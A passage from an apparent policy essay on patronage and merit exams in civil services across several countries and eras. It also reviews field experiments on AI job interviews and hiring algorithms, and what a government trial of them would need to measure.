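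The departments had similar budgets and staffing, and their officers were similar in age and education. The effect was larger in states where the police chief was also under the merit system. At the end of the 1970s, two Supreme Court decisions protected municipal employees everywhere from political dismissal. Towns above the threshold still had to have commissions, but after 1980 they no longer had less crime than towns below it. If exams had reduced crime by selecting better officers, the difference should have continued.

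A 45 percent difference is very large, although Ornaghi argues that variation in how towns reported crime is unlikely to explain it. The evidence on hiring is also weaker than in the customs study. Moreira and Pérez point out that Ornaghi identified police officers by where they lived, and some may have worked in a neighbouring town under different rules, which could hide a real change in who joined the force.

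Patronage can also make the same person perform worse. Britain's Secretary of State for the Colonies could appoint colonial governors at will until 1930, when a reform put the appointments under an independent board without introducing an exam. Xu (2018), in *The Costs of Patronage*, combined governors' career records with colonial accounts from 1854 to 1966 and looked for governors who shared ancestors, schools or aristocratic rank with the minister. In a summary for Microeconomic Insights, Xu reports that these connected governors earned 10 percent more before 1930 because they got the larger and healthier colonies.

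Governors served six-year terms, and the minister in London often changed during a term. Xu could therefore compare the same governor, in the same colony, under a minister who was a friend and under one who was not. Governors raised 4 percent less revenue when the minister was a friend, mainly because they granted more tax exemptions to the settler elite. Both the pay gap and the revenue gap disappeared after 1930. Because the comparison follows the same people, lack of talent cannot explain the lost revenue. Connected governors probably raised less because they had less to fear from doing the job badly. An entrance exam would not have solved this problem if the minister had kept control of later promotions.

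Mexican schools provide the clearest case for hiring by exam. Some new teachers got their posts through a standardised exam and others at the discretion of the teachers' union. Estrada (2019), in *Rules versus Discretion in Public Service*, found that the union's choices had considerably lower value added, meaning they contributed less to pupils' results. An earlier draft, *Rules Rather Than Discretion* (2014), used a difference-in-differences comparison and found gains from exam-hired teachers in junior secondary schools.

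Exam scores did not predict who would teach well. The exam probably helped instead by stopping the union from handing out posts. A selection method that predicts performance poorly can therefore still be better than patronage. Moreira and Pérez caution that better individual teachers do not necessarily make a better school system, because the organisation may adjust in other ways, as the customs houses did.

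These studies measured different things, and few of the reforms consisted only of an exam. The police mandates combined exams with job protection, and the colonial reform changed who approved appointments. Reforms also did not always succeed. In a brief for the Cato Institute, Moreira and Pérez cite an assessment of 71 World Bank-funded civil service reforms, in which an independent agency rated only 42 percent successful.

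### Indonesia's computer test

Indonesia went further than these reforms by replacing human markers with computers. Candidates for its civil service used to fill in paper answer sheets, which Buana and Wirakusuma describe as prone to physical manipulation. Anyone who handled the sheets before the results came out could in principle sell a pass. The National Civil Service Agency introduced a computer-assisted test in 2009, and it became compulsory nationwide in 2014. *Recruitment Of Prospective Civil Servants Towards World Class Bureaucracy In Indonesia* links the test to a 2013 presidential instruction on preventing corruption. The test was meant to keep selection free of "KKN", the Indonesian abbreviation for corruption, collusion and nepotism.

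Candidates answer on a computer, and the software scores them at once using a stored key that fixes the marks for every possible answer. The agency also shows the scores live on YouTube (Cabinet Secretariat of Indonesia, *Minister Warns Test Takers of Middlemen as Civil Service Enrollment Selection Begins*, 2021). Publishing the scores matters at least as much as producing them quickly, because a local official who wanted to raise a nephew's mark would have to change a figure that rivals and journalists had already seen. Brokers would therefore find it much harder to sell promises of a higher mark.

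The test moved control from local offices to the centre. The National Civil Service Agency designed and controlled it, according to a contribution to the *ACCSM+3 International Symposium*. Like any single algorithm, it therefore depends heavily on the honesty of a few people, in this case those with access to the questions or the answer key.

Schools provide the best evidence that computers reduced cheating in Indonesia. *Using technology to prevent fraud in high stakes national school examinations* reports that average scores fell by half a standard deviation when national school exams moved to computers. Pupils had not suddenly learned less, so the old scores must have included a good deal of cheating. Teachers and administrators also benefited from high marks, so they had little reason to stop it. Incentives differ in civil-service exams, where one candidate's false mark can keep another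 from getting a job, but the paper exams were similarly vulnerable to cheating.

There is much less evidence about the officials the test selected. Buana and Wirakusuma surveyed 1,825 candidates just after they had taken it, which is a good way to learn what they thought of the procedure but provides little evidence about whom the state hired. Albariu and Amalia judged the test fairly satisfactory in the city of Baubau, but found that the local personnel office lacked facilities. A comparison of employees at the National Civil Service Agency found no difference in performance between those who had entered through the computer test and those who had not.

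Frick and Gathen (2026), in *Estimating government worker skills*, used wages in similar private jobs to work out the value of traits such as education and cognitive test results, then estimated the skills of government workers from the same traits. They found that Indonesia's changes to hiring after 2000 brought at best small improvements in selection. Their data run from 1988 to 2014 and end just as the computer test became national, so they don't measure the test's effect. They also found that the average skill of government workers fell in years when the state hired more people. A fair test can only rank the people who apply, and a government that fills many posts at once has to accept lower-ranked applicants.

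Middlemen kept offering to help candidates pass after computers took over marking. The Cabinet Secretariat of Indonesia reported that a minister was still warning candidates about them in 2021. Some may do nothing but take money from many candidates and claim credit for those who pass. But the software marks whatever answers it receives, so others could still help candidates cheat without altering the marks, by selling leaked questions, supplying an impostor or having someone control the computer remotely.

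The test also doesn't determine when the government hires. In May 2024 the head of Indonesia's ombudsman suggested postponing recruitment until after the regional elections, so that politicians could not use the jobs in their campaigns. The chair of the State Civil Apparatus Commission, which oversaw merit in the service, replied that the computer test left much less room for politicisation, the news site VOI reported. Both may have been right, since a mayor can promise a district 200 new posts before an election without knowing who will score highest.

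### Where patronage can go when software does the scoring

Governments that introduce AI into hiring usually have to decide which posts it will cover, and customs offices show why that choice matters. An auditor who tested the exam at Burlington in 1888 might have found three honestly filled posts and missed the 18 that no longer required it. An audit that examined only the applications a hiring model had scored would likewise miss the posts filled without it. Auditors would also have to count those posts, before and after the model's introduction, and look for sudden growth in temporary contracts, new job titles or salaries just below a threshold.

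Patronage can also move to a later stage of the same competition. The Pendleton Act at first limited the appointing officer to the four candidates with the highest scores, and from 1888 to the top three. If an AI tool sends a minister an unranked list of 50 suitable people for one post, the minister can appoint any of them, just as with a list of everyone who passed a pass-or-fail exam. The tool might keep out the minister's incompetent friends, which would be an improvement on Brazil's exempt posts, but the minister could still give the job to a competent friend.

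One excuse for exempting posts from exams is that examining every temporary teacher or low-paid clerk by hand costs money, and an emergency may not allow time for a full competition. Software can test thousands of people in a few days at little extra cost. A government that used it only for ordinary entry-level jobs, and kept appointing managers and temporary staff at its own discretion, would find it harder to blame the expense.

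The effect on dismissals is less certain. American customs officials kept their jobs longer partly because politicians could not choose their replacements. A minister who controlled the hiring model's criteria would again have a reason to dismiss the old staff after an election, and the state would lose the experience that seems to have improved the post office. The police evidence suggests that even with independent criteria, officials need direct protection against political dismissal.

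## Who gains from exams, and why exams lose trust

An exam can keep out a minister's friends and still give some candidates an unfair advantage. Some families can pay for more schooling, and some candidates see the questions in advance. AI should therefore be judged against exams as governments actually run them.

### Family background after the Pendleton Act

Moreira and Pérez found in *Who Benefits from Meritocracy?* (2022, revised March 2025) that the exams the Pendleton Act introduced in 1883 brought in people from better-off families than patronage had. They took each newly hired man in the staff registers of the federal departments in Washington from 1871 to 1893 and looked for him in earlier censuses by name, birthplace and approximate age. If a census had recorded him as a child, it usually showed his father's occupation, and two censuses also showed the family's wealth.

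Moreira and Pérez then compared posts that required an exam after 1883, mostly for clerks and copyists, with posts that stayed exempt, including those of labourers and bureau chiefs. Before the reform, the family backgrounds of employees in the two groups had followed similar trends. Managers in the customs houses evaded the exams by creating exempt posts. Managers in Washington don't seem to have done this, since the share of posts there that required an exam stayed at about 60 percent.

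Employees hired by exam came from families about six percentile ranks higher in the national wealth distribution. The share whose father was a professional, such as a lawyer, rose by five percentage points from 11 percent. The share of immigrants fell by four points and the share of immigrants' children by seven. The share of Black employees, which was already low, did not change.

Sons of the richest fifth of families held about 35 percent of the affected posts both before and after the reform. The next-richest fifth gained the most, going from about 15 to 25 percent, and most of that increase came from the poorest fifth's share.

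These results come from a small part of the workforce, because Moreira and Pérez could find full details of the parents for only 12 percent of their sample. But men hired by exam were as likely as others to be found in the censuses, and the fall in immigrants doesn't depend on the matching because the registers themselves recorded birthplaces.

The exam for clerks and copyists tested spelling, copying, handwriting and arithmetic, which ordinary public schools taught. People with only that schooling were the largest group of applicants, and 55 percent of them passed. But by 1893, only 23 percent of those who had passed in the previous decade had received a post, and officials had to choose from the few highest scorers. A little extra schooling could therefore determine who got a post, even though the test was easy.

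### Education and connections

Moreira and Pérez explain the change with a simple model. Each applicant has some education, $e$, and some connections, $c$. The office ranks applicants by

$$\alpha e + (1-\alpha)c$$

and hires from the top. The weight on education, $\alpha$, is low under patronage and higher with an exam. Suppose that three people apply for two posts, and that an exam raises $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.8:

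| Applicant | Education | Connections | Score under patronage | Score with an exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banker's son | 9 | 8 | 8.2 | 8.8 |
| Accountant's son | 7 | 3 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| Labourer's son | 4 | 7 | 6.4 | 4.6 |

Under patronage, jobs go to the sons of bankers and labourers. When an exam is introduced, accountants' sons replace the labourers' sons. Moreira and Pérez call people like the accountants' sons "educated outsiders" because they have schooling but lack useful connections.

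The result depends on each applicant's education and connections. If the labourer's son had 9 for education and 1 for connections, he would come last under patronage, with 2.6, and second with an exam, with 7.4. An exam helps poor applicants if their disadvantage against richer rivals is smaller in getting an education than in getting connections.

A labourer's son could have good connections because party organisations in the cities of the time gave jobs to immigrants and working-class families in return for votes and campaign work. After the reform, fewer new employees came from cities, and fewer came from counties that had voted for the president's party. The shift towards better-off families was about twice as large among applicants from states where access to school was more unequal.

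Government jobs may also have become more respectable once they no longer depended on party work, and so attracted better-off applicants. Moreira and Pérez can't fully separate this from the effect of the exam, though they think the jobs' reputation would have changed more slowly than the staff did. They also cite Kuipers and Sahn, who found that civil service reforms increased the share of immigrants in the governments of smaller American cities. Those reforms often added job security, which would have kept immigrants who already had posts in their jobs, and party organisations may have been weaker in those cities than in Washington.

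None of this is a case for patronage, as Moreira and Pérez warn. Poor families may gain more from a government that works well than they lose in jobs, but the paper leaves that question open.

### China before and after its exams

In China, exams weakened a system that had favoured aristocrats. *Social mobility in the Tang Dynasty as the Imperial Examination rose* (Wen, Wang and Hout, 2024) analysed the tomb epitaphs of 2,636 men from the Tang dynasty (618–907), which typically gave a man's ancestry and career. Over the dynasty, a man's rank came to depend less on descent from an old noble house and more on passing the exam. A father's rank continued to help men who had not passed, but made no difference among those who had.

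The epitaphs belonged to elite men, so they can't show how many farmers' sons rose to office. Luo (2022), in *Faking meritocracy in China 1700 1900*, doubts that the later exams did much for social mobility. Luo argues that historians who compare candidates only with their parents miss the wealth and exam success of grandparents and the wider lineage. Luo concludes that the exam brought together the interests of the state and the elite, and made them look legitimate. Both accounts could be right, since the periods are about eight centuries apart and an exam may displace an aristocracy and later favour the families who have learned how to pass it.

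The exam still mattered to people outside those families, judging by what happened when the government abolished it in September 1905. *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability* (Bai and Jia, 2015) compares 262 prefectures, each with a long-standing quota of candidates who could pass the entry-level exam. Some prefectures had many more places per head than others, so their residents lost more when the exam ended.

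After 1905, those prefectures became more likely to produce members of revolutionary organisations. In the 2015 draft, this probability rose by 7.7 percentage points, nearly half the average, for a prefecture one standard deviation higher in log places per head. Such a prefecture was also about five percentage points more likely to have an early uprising in the 1911 revolution, which ended imperial rule. The same prefectures had not been more likely to join the Boxer Rebellion a few years earlier, so they were probably not just more prone to rebellion in general.

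Bai and Jia think the most likely reason is that commoners had lost hope of rising. Few would have succeeded, since exam graduates and their immediate families made up only about 2 percent of the population. Some officials also sold degrees, and in 1781 the emperor executed 56 in Gansu province for doing so. But commoners apparently still thought the exam a relatively fair route to a better life, and the government replaced it with a less transparent one. In the published version, Bai and Jia (2016) again attribute the unrest mainly to would-be members of the elite. A government that replaces a familiar exam with software may face a milder form of the same problem, even if the software chooses better people.

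### Blind marking and women in Brazil

Examiners' prejudices can also affect who passes. Brazil already hired public employees through formal competitions when its 1988 constitution required selection to be impartial. The constitution did not say how to achieve this, so officials changed each occupation's selection process according to the tests already in use. Federal agencies acted quickly, but the states took several more years. *Designing Gender Equity* (Mocanu 2024) uses that delay to compare men's and women's results in federal and state competitions for the same occupations, with scores extracted from more than 35 million official documents.

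Before the change, women who applied were less likely than men to succeed. The reform narrowed this hiring gap by about 44 percent. Women's scores rose in the written exams, which had become anonymous, while the gap in interview scores stayed the same. Women also became slightly more likely to apply.

Making all the written exams for a job anonymous reduced the gap by about a third. Adding an anonymous written exam to an interview had a similar effect, and replacing an interview with such an exam cut the gap by about 41 percent. But where a job already had both, dropping the interview made no difference. Mocanu's explanation is that an interview lets in bias but also gives examiners information about the individual. Without that information, they may rely more on their assumptions about women in general and fail to recognise the best female candidates.

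### The American exam that disappeared

An exam can lose legitimacy even when nobody cheats. In 1974 the US government introduced the Professional and Administrative Career Examination (PACE), a written test for entry to 118 occupations. According to GAO's *Employment Examinations* (1979), a report by Congress's audit office, 58 percent of white applicants passed, compared with 12 percent of Black applicants. Applicants needed a score of at least 90 to have a realistic chance of a job, and about one in six white applicants reached it, compared with one in 500 Black applicants.

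The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which ran the PACE test, said that scores clearly predicted performance at work. The auditors accepted its general method but found large gaps in the evidence. OPM had analysed the work in detail for only 27 of the 118 occupations, and had compared scores with job performance in only three. It had not checked whether the test was equally fair to different races. PACE may well have been valid, but OPM had not shown this for most of the jobs.

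In January 1979 Angel Luevano and two other unsuccessful applicants sued on behalf of Black and Hispanic candidates. In their complaint, quoted in LDF Recollection's *Luevano v. Campbell Appendix to Background Memorandum*, they said the test shut out so many of these candidates that it could leave the higher ranks of the executive branch racially segregated. The two sides settled in January 1981, and the court gave final approval to their agreement, known as the Luevano consent decree, that November. OPM denied breaking the law but agreed to phase out PACE and develop alternatives.

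The Justice Department's *Motion to Terminate the Consent Decree* (2025) sets out the decree's terms. A replacement test had an "adverse impact" if Black or Hispanic applicants got jobs at a significantly lower rate than white applicants, or at less than 80 percent of the white rate. If 10 in 100 white applicants got jobs, for example, a rate below 8 in 100 for Black applicants counted as adverse impact. In the meantime, agencies could hire graduates with high marks directly through the Outstanding Scholar programme, and could favour applicants who spoke Spanish or knew Hispanic culture.

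OPM dropped PACE at once without a replacement. GAO's *Appointments to Professional and Administrative Career Positions* (1984) found that OPM still had no new competitive exam three years later. During the 1980s OPM developed six other tests, but those with the highest validity also had the greatest adverse impact. In 1990 it tried Administrative Careers With America, which combined a test of reasoning with questions about applicants' backgrounds. Agencies rarely used the written test after the mid-1990s, and some turned to a 156-question form on which applicants rated themselves.

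In *Sunsetting Luevano One Test at a Time*, OPM's director, Kupor (2026), announced the form's retirement in February 2026. Kupor says it was an even worse predictor of candidates' quality than the written test, and that without strong exams, people too often got jobs through connections, degrees or their own claims. He is defending his government's policy and gives no figures, but critics outside government describe a similar problem. In *Beyond the checkbox*, Madison and Menchaca (2025) report that 90 percent of federal jobs rely on self-assessment. Applicants who know the unwritten rules copy keywords from the notice and rate themselves as experts, while capable people who answer modestly fail at the first step.

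The decree was part of the reason, but Madison and Menchaca put more weight on cost. A new assessment may take 18 months and cost $250,000 or more, and federal jobs have become more specialised. Fear of lawsuits adds to the expense. Self-assessment costs almost nothing and rarely leads to a lawsuit.

The decree ended on 1 August 2025. The Justice Department had argued that it was unworkable and discriminated by race, but the court never ruled on those arguments. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Luevano v. Ezell*, both sides agreed that the decree had expired by its own terms, and the judge dismissed the case at their joint request. The government can now try a general exam again, but finding one that is both valid and open to all groups is still difficult.

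### Coaching and leaked papers

Coaching is as old as the American exams. Moreira and Pérez found newspaper advertisements for tutors as early as 1883, and commercial preparation books followed. Richer applicants could presumably buy more help. But the advantage of better-off families was greatest just after the reform and then shrank somewhat, so poorer applicants may have caught up as they learned what the exam required. The Civil Service Commission also published sample questions, so people without a tutor could practise too.

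A leaked paper does more damage, because it helps only those who have paid or know the right person. In August 2026 police in Mumbai arrested six people, three of them officials of the state's public service commission, over a leaked exam for drug inspectors. They had allegedly obtained the questions and passed them on (*Three MPSC officials among six held over drug inspector exam paper leak*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

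That same month, protests over recruitment exams forced the government of Jharkhand, a state in eastern India, into a much larger retreat. On 9 August it agreed to cancel one exam, but talks failed because the protesters wanted another cancelled too, according to Ranjan's *Jharkhand agrees to cancel JPSC-PT, but sixth round of talks fails* (2026). By 19 August it had cancelled 22 exams and ordered an investigation into 23 others. The exams dated from 2014 onwards and covered posts from forest officer to assistant professor. The Pioneer's *Jharkhand exam row* (2026) reports that the government wanted to restore confidence after allegations of malpractice.

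Around 2,000 people who had passed one of the exams and already worked for the state marched in protest against the cancellations. They accepted an investigation but wanted it to punish only the guilty. "Tell us our crime," said one of them, Kaushal Kumar. If an authority can't work out who cheated, it must either leave cheats in their jobs or dismiss honest people with them. A leader of the original protests demanded a monitoring committee and a full audit of recruitment, so cancelling the exams had not restored his trust.

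### What AI could inherit and what it could ease

AI could easily have the same class bias as exams. A hiring model also gives some weight to education, even if nobody has set that weight, because it may reward a well-known university, a polished writing style or an unpaid internship. Removing names won't prevent this. The exams of 1883 were anonymous and included no questions about candidates' fathers, but they still favoured the sons of professionals.

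An audit could also miss the problem. Someone who checked only race in 1883 would have seen no change. Moreira and Pérez had to match staff lists with old censuses to find the exams' effect on poorer families. A government that wants to know whether its software favours the well-off would need to collect similar information about applicants.

AI could make exam preparation more or less unequal. If an agency keeps its scoring criteria secret, coaches who have worked out which answers score well can sell that knowledge. The agency could reduce their advantage by publishing sample answers with their scores, much as the Civil Service Commission published questions. Applicants could also practise with a chatbot, which many people can afford more easily than a tutor.

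The best use of AI may be to replace self-assessment. The US government receives more than 22 million applications a year for at most 300,000 jobs, and Madison and Menchaca consider tests that need human markers unworkable on that scale. Software could mark a short piece of realistic work from every applicant. Even an imperfect test of this kind could improve on a form that rewards boasting, but OPM's experience with PACE suggests that agencies should check its validity for each job. They may also find, as OPM did, that the most accurate version excludes the most minority applicants. Agencies can use software to test many alternatives quickly, but somebody still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a more equal result.

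Mocanu's findings suggest that agencies should be careful about what they replace with software. An anonymous, consistently scored test could help women where agencies select candidates by interview alone. If a good written exam already exists, replacing the interview with an AI score might achieve little, unless the score provides information about candidates that the exam does not.

AI could also make leaks less valuable by writing different questions for each candidate, so that a stolen paper would help with only one version. The agency would then have to show that all the versions were equally hard, or candidates would have a new reason to complain. Records of who received which questions, and when, might also help investigators separate cheats from honest candidates, as Jharkhand's 2,000 employees were asking their government to do.

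## Field experiments with AI interviews and hiring algorithms

Software can assess far more applicants than human markers can, but a government also needs to know whether it helps to choose better ones. The most direct evidence comes from field experiments that randomly assign real applicants to different hiring procedures. Nearly all of these experiments took place in private hiring, where employers generally want capable staff, whereas a patron filling government jobs may want something else.

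### When managers overruled a test

Firms had tried to limit managers' discretion in hiring before AI interviewers existed. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers saw the test's recommendation but could overrule it. An earlier version of the paper reports that the firms introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, and that employees stayed about 15 percent longer afterward.

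Hoffman and colleagues found that, among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who seemed to overrule a hiring test more often made worse hires on average. If managers usually overruled the test because they had noticed something it missed, those who did so most should have made better hires. Managers were not randomly assigned to overrule the test, so other differences between them may explain part of the result, and some of their decisions to overrule it were probably right.

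The managers may have judged people badly. *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary from the NBER, an American economics research organisation, adds that managers may also have preferences that don't match the firm's interests. A manager who hires a friend is doing much the same as a minister who does so, except that the firm's owners lose money and have a reason to stop it.

### An AI interviewer in the Philippines

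The largest experiment with AI interviews took place at PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines for big American and European companies. Jabarian and Henkel report in *Voice AI in Firms* (2026) that applicants interviewed by an AI were 12 percent more likely to get a job offer than those interviewed by a human. An earlier version of the paper (2025) describes the experiment in detail.

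The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. The experiment randomly assigned about 60 percent of the eligible applicants to an AI interviewer and 20 percent to a human one, while the remaining 20 percent could choose. The AI interviewer, a voice agent built on an LLM, told applicants at the start of the call that it was an AI. It followed the same guide as the human recruiters, covering up to 14 topics and asking follow-up questions based on the applicant's answers. Applicants then took a standard test of language and analytical skills. Human recruiters reviewed the interview and test scores and made every hiring decision, so the experiment tested AI's use in collecting information about applicants, not in deciding whom to hire.

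| Outcome per 1,000 applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 87 | 97 |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 |
| Still employed after one month | 46 | 54 |

Job starts rose by 18 percent and one-month retention, measured across everyone who applied, by 17 percent. Retention rose because the firm made more offers and more of the people who accepted turned up, not because those who started work stayed longer. In both groups, 82 percent of those who started were still there a month later. The 2026 version adds that the productivity of the people hired did not fall. Most of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI to conduct worse interviews, and almost half had expected lower retention.

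Jabarian and Henkel think the AI did better because it collected fuller and more consistent information. It covered ten or more topics in half of its interviews, while human recruiters did so in a quarter of theirs. In the 2026 version they call this "controlled variance". The agent adapted to each applicant but kept to the same structure, so its interviews were closer to a common exam than those of dozens of recruiters with their own habits. When one recruiter asks about shift work and another forgets to, the difference between two applicants' records partly reflects who interviewed them.

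The recruiters may also have become more lenient. They gave AI-interviewed applicants fewer low scores and more middling ones, but no more high scores. They also relied less on the interview and more on the language test than when they interviewed applicants themselves. Human interviewers ended more conversations early, for instance because an applicant lived too far away. These differences could explain some of the extra offers even if the AI interviews revealed nothing more about the applicants. The steady productivity of the new staff suggests that any leniency did little harm.

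The AI interviews also had practical problems. Seven percent had technical failures, and another 5 percent ended because the applicant refused to talk to an AI. Recruiters took longer to review interviews they had not conducted. For successful applicants who had applied remotely, the median time from interview to offer rose from 2.6 to 6.7 days, and the whole process took 22 days instead of 19. An agency with a similar backlog might be tempted to let the software make the decisions too, which this experiment did not test.

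Of the applicants who chose between an AI and a human interviewer, 78 percent chose the AI. Convenience was probably a major reason, since the AI could call at any hour, so the figure doesn't necessarily mean that applicants approved of AI in hiring. Those who chose the AI had slightly lower test scores, averaging 3.1 out of 6 in language compared with 3.4 for those who chose a human. An agency that offered a choice would have to make sure that recruiters did not treat an applicant's choice as a sign of weakness.

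### Better shortlists from fewer applicants

Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, studied what an AI interview adds to a CV, whereas the Philippine experiment compared two interviewers. They ran two experiments at micro1, a recruitment platform whose AI questions applicants for 30 to 40 minutes and rates their skills. Two of the researchers are affiliated with micro1.

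In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four junior technical jobs completed the AI interview. Applicants were randomly assigned to a recruiter who saw either the AI's report or only the CV and an automated CV score. Each recruiter drew up a shortlist, and a hiring manager interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which group they came from. Of the candidates shortlisted with the report, 46 percent passed this interview, compared with 29 percent of those shortlisted without it.

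The second experiment put the AI interview into an ordinary competition for a junior software job with 34,493 applicants. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from each group, and 19 in the AI group passed the final interview, compared with 12 in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance. The first experiment's result is more certain, but its margin of error still runs from about 1 to 34 percentage points. Aka and colleagues consider their estimates the upper end of what AI interviews can achieve, because CVs reveal least about junior candidates. They had no data on how well anyone did the job.

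The reports seem to have helped by exposing false claims. About 21 percent of those who completed the AI interview in the second experiment had listed a required skill in which the AI found no ability. An outside software developer checked 60 interviews, agreed with 96 percent of the AI's ratings, and rated the applicant lower in the rest. This is encouraging for governments that now rely on applicants' ratings of themselves, although programming skills are easier to check than judgement or tact.

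Only a quarter of the applicants micro1 invited to an AI interview completed it. Aka and colleagues estimate that applicants spent about 53 hours on interviews for each hour recruiters saved. Those who dropped out were not clearly less able, but they may have been less determined to find work, because five months later they were less likely to report a new job than even the people who failed the AI interview.

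In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on why people drop out. They advertised three real technology jobs in the United States and randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to different next steps. Of those who only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85 percent did so. Of those asked to book a live online interview, 68 percent took part, though this group had only 94 people. Of those asked to record answers to written questions without an interviewer, 40 percent finished.

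The drop was just as steep among well-qualified applicants. Of those with a college degree, for example, 87 percent clicked the link but only 41 percent completed a recorded interview. Women were five percentage points less likely than men to complete one. Telling applicants that AI would score the answers made no clear difference, so the recorded format itself seems to have deterred them. In a separate survey experiment, people thought recorded interviews were less fair and that employers invited more competitors to them.

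### Human scores and software scores

Avery and colleagues then had humans and software score the same 1,019 recorded interviews. Four professional recruiters watched or listened to the answers. A widely used commercial AI tool, trained on more than 125,000 interviews that experts had rated, read only the transcripts. A year later, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn.

The AI's scores predicted who had found a new job or role better than the human scores did. Applicants whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were 7 percentage points more likely to have found one, compared with 4 points for the human scores. When the researchers used both scores together, the human score added almost no predictive power. But even the AI's score explained only about 2 percent of the variation in who found a new job, and finding a job doesn't show that someone does it well. The result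 is therefore a stronger reason to doubt the recruiters' judgement than to trust the AI's.

The recruiters' scoring had several weaknesses. Their first impression of an applicant influenced the later marks, so each applicant's scores on the five questions were nearly the same. Their marks also varied with the time of day. They bunched their marks so closely that the same score was the cutoff for both the top tenth and the top quarter of applicants. An employer who wanted only the top tenth would have had to choose among many people with equal marks. In a ministry, a tie of that size would give a minister as much freedom to choose among candidates as a pass-or-fail exam would. The AI's scores were more spread out and left fewer ties.

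Men made up 63 percent of the recruiters' top quarter and 48 percent of the AI's. The AI's shortlist also had more Black and Hispanic applicants. The recruiters could hear or see the applicants, whereas the AI could detect sex or race only if the words of an answer revealed it. As with Brazil's anonymous exams, hiding who was speaking may have helped women.

Other hiring software has had worse results for minorities. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4 million applications to many employers that all used screening algorithms from one vendor. Black applicants sent about 26 percent of their applications to positions where the outcomes met the American standard for adverse impact against them. Of the people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4 percent from all ten, which is more than chance would produce. The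 data come from ordinary use rather than an experiment, so they don't show whether human screeners would have been fairer. But they show that the harm from a shared algorithm, which Kleinberg and Raghavan described in theory, can affect real applicants.

### From a firm to a ministry

The experiments show that AI can give employers better information, which those who want good staff will use to hire them. But a patron may want a candidate he already knows is weak. When Brazilian mayors won elections, their less competent supporters gained more than abler ones did, and a fuller interview would not have changed the mayors' minds. None of the trials here included a politician trying to get a client hired. At PSG, for example, a rota assigned applicants to recruiters, who had no obvious reason to favour any of them.

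Better information could even help a patron. A long conversation gives an official more material to justify a decision already made, and an applicant who talks freely about career goals may reveal political views. But a full transcript also gives an auditor or a rejected candidate something to examine. Whether it protects merit depends on who can read it and what they can do about it. At micro1, recruiters usually didn't open the transcripts or videos, and Aka and colleagues could not see the prompts that produced the ratings.

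The finding about managers who overruled the test may apply best to the civil service. If managers in firms choose worse staff when they depart from a recommendation, a minister with supporters to reward will probably do no better. A firm can respond by restricting its managers, because someone above them wants the business to succeed, but in a ministry the person at the top may want the exception. A civil service would therefore need an independent commission to approve departures from the ranking, or at least a law requiring officials to publish their reasons.

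Governments also have a fixed number of posts. PSG's recruiters made an offer to anyone who seemed good enough, and its clients needed a steady supply of staff, so the AI could raise the number of offers without taking a job from anyone else. A tax office with 500 vacancies can't appoint 12 percent more people, even if their interviews went better. AI would have to improve the choice between applicants. The Philippine experiment offers less evidence of that, since the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive but apparently stayed no longer after starting. The micro1 experiments are closer to a civil-service competition because their shortlists had limited places, but the experiments had far fewer finalists.

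Retention is also a poor measure of success in government. Call centres lose staff so quickly that a recruiter can count a month's stay as a success. Civil servants often have secure jobs, and a party worker with no better prospects may stay for decades. Where appointees leave when their patron loses an election, high retention might instead mean that the same party kept winning.

Dropouts matter more to a merit system than to a firm. A firm can lose most of its applicants if it still finds enough good ones, but open competition is supposed to give everyone a fair chance. A demanding interview could also favor applicants with connections, since people who have been promised a job have a strong reason to finish the interview. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants have a sponsor in the ministry. If 80 percent of them complete the interview but only 25 percent of the others do, the sponsored applicants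 go from 10 percent of the field to 26 percent before scoring begins.

The evidence is also limited to call-centre staff and technology workers, mostly junior ones. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian cautions that voice AI is probably best suited to structured roles with many applicants. Tax helplines and benefits offices have plenty of such jobs. The experiments offer much less guidance on choosing a prison governor or a policy adviser, and patrons often value senior posts most.

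### What a civil-service trial would have to measure

A trial in government should begin by measuring political and personal ties. Researchers could match applicants and appointees to lists of party members, candidates and donors, as Colonnelli and colleagues did in Brazil, and compare the results with and without AI interviews. They would need many more appointments than the micro1 experiments had. If 10 percent of appointees normally have party ties and AI would halve that share, a trial would need about 430 appointments in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. If researchers randomly assigned whole offices instead of individual applicants, they might need twice as many, because appointments in one office tend to resemble each other.

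Assigning whole offices to AI or human interviews would still be worthwhile, because a patron can respond to a new procedure in ways that affect everyone there. He can change the job description, press the official who writes the prompt or move a vacancy outside the competition. If only half of an office's applicants had AI interviews, he could focus his efforts on those with human interviewers. Researchers would see less favouritism in the AI group, but the office as a whole might have as much as before.

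The researchers should also record every departure from the software's ranking, which official ordered it, and any ties between that official and the person who benefited. They could then follow these appointees at work to see whether the exceptions turned out well, as Hoffman and colleagues did for those made by managers, instead of counting every exception as favouritism.

Performance measures should come from someone the minister does not control, as the American post offices' error counts did. A tax office might use errors that outside auditors find, and a helpline could have independent listeners check its answers. Supervisors' ratings would be less useful, because a supervisor who owes his job to the minister may praise the minister's other appointees.

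Agencies should report how many people dropped out in each group, including women, poorer applicants and people with disabilities. They should also report how many rejected candidates asked for reasons, how many appealed and how often an appeal changed the result. The firms' experiments had no real equivalent of this last measure. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, examined 40 works on AI recruitment and found none that tested usefulness, fairness, privacy and security together. A government would need evidence on all four before making an AI interview compulsory.

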